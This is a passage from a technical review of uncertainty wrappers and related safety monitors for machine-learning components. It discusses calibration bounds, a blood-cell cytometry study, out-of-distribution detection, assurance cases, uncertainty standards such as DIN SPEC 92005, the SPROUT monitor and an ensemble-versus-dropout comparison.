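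The wrapper's bound instead holds with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration set. A conformal predictor can also give this stronger guarantee. In the example, solving c⁹⁹ = 0.0001 shows that its coverage is at least 91.1% with 99.99% confidence. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the error rate for a leaf with 99 images and no errors. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee of this kind for the coverage of a single conformal predictor, and show that it approaches the usual one as the calibration set grows. With about 10,000 calibration images, the standard deviation of the coverage in the example is only 0.1 percentage points. The difference between the two guarantees matters most for small groups, such as the rare conditions that a wrapper puts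 in their own leaves.

### Blood cells from 33 donors

The blood cell study by Jöckel and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption that calibration cases are independent and on the claim that experts can interpret the wrapper. It concerns flow cytometry, in which a machine sends cells past a laser one at a time and measures the light from several fluorescent markers. Specialists usually identify the cell types by drawing boundaries in plots of the marker intensities. In this study, small neural networks identified lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, and three of their subtypes, including natural killer cells.

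Besides the marker intensities, the trees could use factors that describe a cell's surroundings in the plot. A density factor measures how many cells of the same sample lie nearby. A homogeneity factor measures the share of the cell's cluster, found by a clustering algorithm, that received the same label from the network. Density lowered the Brier score for lymphocytes from 0.00286 to 0.00259. For natural killer cells, density and homogeneity together lowered it from 0.00486 to 0.00438. For the other two subtypes, where the networks were already very accurate, extra factors brought no improvement.

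A density value can't be checked by looking out of the window, as rain can, because it depends on the smoothing in the density calculation and on every other cell in the sample. A path through the tree is still a short list of questions, but a specialist can't easily say whether a threshold of 0.3 is sensible. The Brier score improved by about 10%, but the tree became somewhat harder to read.

Jöckel and colleagues made up for some of this by colouring each cell by its uncertainty in the kind of plot that specialists already use. In one sample, the dark cells showed that the manual boundary was in the wrong place and the network was right. In another, two cell populations overlapped so much that only a new blood sample or different markers would help. These explanations are useful, but they come from seeing where the uncertain cells lie, and the same plot could be coloured using an ensemble's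 estimates. The first sample also shows a problem with the calibration, which counts every disagreement with the manual labels as a network error, even when the labels are wrong.

The binomial calculation treats the 2,294,156 measured cells in the calibration set as independent, so its bounds can be much too tight. The cells come from only 33 donors, about 70,000 each, and cells from one donor went through the same preparation and manual sorting. Something unusual about a single donor can therefore cause thousands of similar errors. A standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. Even with a ρ of only 0.01, the 2.3 million cells would provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones.

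Jöckel and colleagues used the wrapper's estimates to calculate a range for the share of each cell type in a blood sample. The range usually included the true share, but it was too narrow for one sample in which the network was wrong, which is when the wrapper is most needed. They name the dependence between cells as a possible cause, and add that independent data would require an unrealistic number of blood samples.

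The traffic sign study has a milder version of the problem. Its calibration images come from 392 series, each showing one physical sign. Groß and colleagues altered every series in 28 ways and used ten images from each version, for 280 images per series. A leaf with the minimum of 200 images could in principle contain images of just one sign.

Jöckel and colleagues tested the wrapper on 34 donors whose data had not been used for training or calibration, and measured an overconfidence between 0.00001 and 0.00054. This is better evidence for the wrapper than an argument about assumptions, because new donors should have revealed the problem if the dependence had ruined the bounds. But overconfidence is a squared quantity, so small values look more harmless than they are. For natural killer cells, the variant with the best Brier score had an overconfidence of 0.00024. Uncertainty estimates about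 15 percentage points too low for 1% of the cells would be enough to produce this, although the network's overall error rate on these cells is only about 0.7%. The figure is also about 300 times that of the pedestrian tree. Part of the difference must come from the lower confidence level, 99% instead of 99.99%, but the study gives no way to separate that from the effect of having so few donors.

All 100 donors were healthy, so the test gives little evidence about patients, whose blood may look quite different. For the next calibration, adding donors would help far more than adding cells per donor. Engineers could also calculate each donor's error rate and base the margin on how much these rates vary. The bounds would be wider but would reflect the number of people in the data.

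## 2024 to 2026: Unfamiliar inputs, standards and evidence from other groups

The blood cell wrapper would give a leukaemia patient's cells the same bounds as healthy ones, because every cell ends up in some leaf of the tree and the error counts in the leaves all come from healthy donors. In Kläs's design, the scope check, usually a list of declared limits, is meant to catch such cases. Out-of-distribution detection has the same purpose but learns from data which inputs are familiar.

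### Declared limits and learned detectors

An engineer declares a limit in advance, for example "the GPS position is in Germany". An auditor can read the rule, test it at the border and confirm that it matches the conditions of the test data. But the rule covers only changes that somebody expected. If Germany introduces a new road sign, a car there still passes the check. A detector that compares images with the training data might flag the new sign, even though nobody listed it.

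A stop sign in New York has the opposite effect because it looks almost the same as a German one. The detector will probably not flag it, but the GPS check puts the probability of being out of scope at 100%. The detector may better indicate whether the output is right, but only the GPS check reflects where the developers tested the recogniser. A car can run both checks. If each gives an upper bound on the probability of its own kind of departure from the scope, the sum of the two bounds is an upper bound on the probability that either kind occurs.

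Such a bound is hard to get from a detector, because a detector measures distance. SafeML, the distance-based method from Fraunhofer IESE and its partners, can separate familiar from unfamiliar data. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024), artificially corrupted images were further from the training data than ordinary test images on every distance measure tried. Farhad, Sorokos, Akram and Aslansefat (2024) then proposed the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE), which converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1.

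Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) explains the conversion. The engineers corrupted photographs of German traffic signs with effects such as blur and fog, so that a recogniser did progressively worse on them. For each of 1,500 batches of 50 images, they recorded the share of wrong outputs and the statistical distance from the training data. They then fitted a quadratic curve that predicts the share of wrong outputs from the distance. At runtime, the program calculates the distance for a new batch and uses the curve to estimate the share of wrong outputs.

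They tried this on ten familiar and ten unfamiliar batches in each of two tasks:

| Task | Familiar data | Score | Unfamiliar data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | German traffic signs | 0 to 0.112 | House numbers | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Detecting people | Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.012 to 0.152 | Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 0.434 to 0.466 |

House numbers are an easy contrast because they aren't traffic signs. The street scenes are a harder test, and SCUE still separated them clearly from the everyday photographs. The meaning of SCUE's score is less clear. If it is the probability of being out of scope, it should be close to 1 for every batch of street scenes, because the demonstration treats all of them as out of scope. With a score of 0.45 and a quality bound of 1.7%, the wrapper's formula would give a total uncertainty of 1 − 0.983 × 0.55, or about 46%, instead of 100%.

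The score makes more sense as an expected error rate, which is what the curve predicts. The post doesn't report how often the person detector was wrong on the street scenes, so the estimate of 0.45 can't be checked. The true error rate on the house numbers is 100%, because the recogniser can only output traffic signs, but nine of the ten batches received a lower estimate. The estimates are close, but they aren't upper bounds. A curve fitted through the middle of the data will be too low for some batches, and the post gives no confidence limit.

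Fresh data could supply a limit for blur and fog, but not for kinds of change on which nobody has collected data. That is why Kläs and Sembach assumed the worst outside the scope. SCUE replaces their assumption with a guess that unfamiliar data will behave like corrupted familiar data.

SCUE also evaluates 50 images together, whereas the wrapper has to give a bound for the current one. SCUE can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Replacing one image in a batch of 50 changes this distance by at most 1/50, or 0.02. Even a batch of 50 randomly chosen familiar images has an average distance of about 0.12 from the distribution it came from, so the effect of a single strange sign is too small to distinguish from random variation. SCUE could detect that the camera lens has fogged up or that the car has entered a country with different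 signs, but only after enough images.

The demonstration also uses measurements from the recogniser's second-to-last layer. This loses one of the wrapper's practical advantages, because a company that buys a finished model may not have access to its layers.

### From a bound to a safety argument

The argument for using wrappers in certification depends on how their output would fit into an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 definition of an assurance case as an auditable argument for a top-level claim, with its evidence and explicit assumptions. Assurance cases can build on each other. For example, a supplier argues for the safety properties of a component, and the manufacturer uses that argument in the assurance case for the whole vehicle after checking that each component's guarantees match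 what the other components require. Assumptions that no component can fulfil become restrictions on how people may use the system.

Kläs and his colleagues have written about assurance cases for AI components since at least 2021, when they published *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components*. The group's *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) covers numerical evidence from both testing and operation. A wrapper can provide both kinds, because its error counts come from tests and its estimates change with the situation on the road.

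Suppose a supplier wants to claim that at most one in 200 of the sign readings a car acts on is wrong. The car ignores every output whose error bound is above 0.5%. If the bounds hold for the remaining leaves, the error rate among the accepted outputs can't exceed 0.5%, because it is an average of rates that are each at most 0.5%. The calibration counts are the evidence for the claim. The claim also depends on assumptions, such as a representative calibration set, and on other parts of the car, such as a working rain sensor.

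The wrapper suits this use well because the claim is about a long-run rate, so a bound on each leaf's average is enough. The van that drives only at night would still violate the assumption that the calibration set is representative, but whoever writes the assurance case at least has to state that assumption.

But one in 200 is a weak claim for a safety function. To show an error rate below one in a million with 99% confidence, the supplier would need about 4.6 million independent calibration images with no errors. A stricter claim for the whole car therefore has to rely on other safeguards, such as a map or an attentive driver. Engineers can multiply the error rates only if the failures are independent, but heavy rain makes it harder for both the camera and the driver to see.

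The wrapper can also fail. If the rain sensor sticks at zero, the wrapper assigns images taken in heavy rain to the dry leaf, and in the poster's example the bound falls from 1.7% to 0.2% when it should rise. The assurance case has to cover the extra sensors and software as well as the recogniser. An ensemble without outside inputs avoids this fault, and with fresh calibration data it could support the same kind of claim. Unlike the ensemble, the wrapper lets the assessor read the conditions behind each bound and lets the supplier revise them without retraining the model.

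It is uncertain whether an assessor would accept any of this. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems* cites automotive standards and the EU AI Act as reasons for a systematic approach to uncertainty, but adds that it is often unclear what counts as compliance, which delays certification. Specialists elsewhere in Fraunhofer don't start from a preference for estimates made outside the model. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, written jointly with Volkswagen, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) argue that every standard technique has strengths and weaknesses and that the choice should depend on the requirements of the use case. Deuschel, Foltyn and colleagues recommend uncertainty quantification for complying with the AI Act, and their overview includes both methods that modify the network and methods applied afterwards.

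### What the standards cover

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official text of DIN SPEC 92005, groups its requirements and recommendations under twelve headings. Several of these, including "situation awareness", "separation of concerns", "statistical confidence" and "overconfidence", correspond closely to Kläs's arguments. Others cover calibration, how well people can understand the results and the method, and integration into the larger system.

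The document covers more than wrappers. Its overview has one section on model-agnostic methods, which work with any model, and another on model-specific ones. It also has two detailed use cases. In the first, a drone lands by combining data from several sensors, including a probabilistic estimate of where the landing pad is. The second is traffic sign recognition, illustrated with a diagram of an uncertainty wrapper and an example decision tree.

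A consortium wrote and approved the document. In Fraunhofer IESE's article about the document, Kläs recommends it but concedes, "As Deputy Chairman, I am certainly somewhat biased". The wrapper's inclusion therefore shows that the consortium found it a useful example, but isn't independent evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

According to DIN's scope statement, DIN SPEC 92005 sets no requirements for the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions and health protection, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The exclusion also covers assistance systems. This is the document's most important limit for certification. An engineer can use it to choose and describe an uncertainty method for a pedestrian detector, but not to determine whether an uncertainty of 1.7% is acceptable. Certification would require such a limit and an assessor to check it, so following DIN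 SPEC 92005 doesn't make a product certified. DIN's newer *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) covers the detection of performance losses that don't result from an attack, which is closer to the scope problem.

ISO/IEC is preparing an international version, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (TS 25223), which entered the work programme on 6 August 2024. Its published record still gives stage 20.00, when a working group prepares a draft. ISO/IEC assigned it to a joint working group on functional safety and AI, so safety engineers should have a say in it. IEC's proposal of the same title gives the need for "objectively verifiable criteria" as the reason for including requirements, and outlines the same sequence of topics as the German document, from terminology to requirements.

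The two projects also share some organisations. IABG's *ai assurance* explains that this German testing and engineering company initiated DIN SPEC 92005, that the document became the basis for TS 25223, and that work led by IABG should last until early 2028. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project, funded by the German government, that contributes to the same specification. If wrappers appear in the final text, people who helped to promote them will again be partly responsible.

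Industrial use is further along than formal approval. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* reports that the institute and the automotive engineering company IAV applied a wrapper to an existing AI component, but it mentions no certified product.

### Evidence from other groups

SPROUT, a safety monitor from the University of Florence, has much in common with the wrapper. It surrounds a classifier without changing it and tries to recognise wrong outputs. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli introduced it in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023). Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues tested it on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026). SPROUT was developed separately from the wrapper, as were the methods based on Dirichlet distributions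 that other researchers also call "uncertainty wrappers".

SPROUT combines several uncertainty measures. For images it uses five:

- the classifier's highest probability
- how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the possible answers
- agreement with one other network
- average agreement with five other networks
- how well a network trained to reproduce familiar images can reproduce this one

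A second model, trained on labelled examples of right and wrong outputs, uses these values to accept or reject each output. Rejecting an output doesn't correct it, but a car can slow down when an answer is missing. A wrong answer that looks normal would not trigger that response.

Khokhar and colleagues measure success by the share of all outputs that are wrong but not rejected. For one network that classified photographs of food, SPROUT reduced this share from 16.7% to 3.3%, catching about 80% of the errors. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but few on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. SPROUT did best with a simple classifier for network traffic that was wrong 22.63% of the time. It rejected 22.64% of that classifier's outputs and let no errors through. The monitors made classification four to five times slower.

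SPROUT gives no upper bound on the error rate among the outputs it accepts. As with an ensemble, counting errors on fresh data would provide one. That data must come from the intended application because results vary widely between datasets, and a monitor that works well on a food dataset can fail on a flower dataset.

In the image monitor, agreement with the five other networks accounted for 48% of the total importance of the second model's inputs, more than any other measure. This supports using disagreement between networks as a quality factor in Kläs's tree. The reproduction measure, which is meant to detect unfamiliar images, accounted for only 9%. That fits the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so few can have been truly unfamiliar.

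Khokhar and colleagues cite SafeML but none of Kläs's papers, and they don't include an uncertainty wrapper in their benchmark. The only direct comparisons between wrappers and the mainstream methods discussed so far therefore come from Kläs's own group. An informative outside test would use the same recogniser and calibration images for a wrapper, an ensemble and SPROUT, then compare how many outputs each could accept at a given error bound. Running the wrapper with and without its rain and GPS data would show how much of any advantage comes from the extra sensors.

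Recent evidence on the mainstream methods is mixed. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared a ten-network ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout on simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The networks learned from 85 simulations with different steel thicknesses and predicted how far one point on the beam would move at 101 moments during a crash. Each method gave a band of two standard deviations on either side of its prediction, which should contain about 95% of the true values if the errors follow a normal distribution.

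On five further crashes, the ensemble's band contained an average of only 42.2% of the true values, while the dropout band contained all of them. But the ensemble's predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% against 4.50%. In the two crashes with the lowest coverage, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly but had the same bias, and the band contained only 5% and 6% of the true values. Coverage was 65% to 67% in the other three because the tenth network had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the band.

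The study used concrete dropout, a variant in which the network learns the dropout rates during training. All 25 rates started at 0.10 and ended between about 0.08 and 0.14. Learning the rates partly addresses the objection that dropout depends on settings the designer chooses, but the designer still decides where to put the dropout layers and how strongly to penalise extreme rates.

Five crashes are a very small sample, and the 101 values from each crash are points on a single curve, so they are not independent tests. The dropout band missed no values in the five crashes. By the exact binomial formula, it could still miss at least one value in up to 45% of new crashes, at 95% confidence. Three of the test crashes had a steel thickness above the 2.6 mm maximum that Chavare gives for that part. A declared thickness limit would have flagged those three, but the ensemble did worst on the two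 crashes within the range.

The percentages don't transfer to traffic signs, because a classifier outputs a category with no band around it. But the ensemble failed because its members shared a mistake, which can also happen with traffic signs, as in the example of stop signs with stickers. The result also weakens the inference that a wrapper that beats ensembles would probably beat dropout too, because dropout can beat ensembles. Neither method had a calibration step in this study, and Chavare names recalibration and conformal prediction as possible next steps. His advice that "calibration must be measured, not assumed" is close to Kläs's position, although he reached it with in-model methods.
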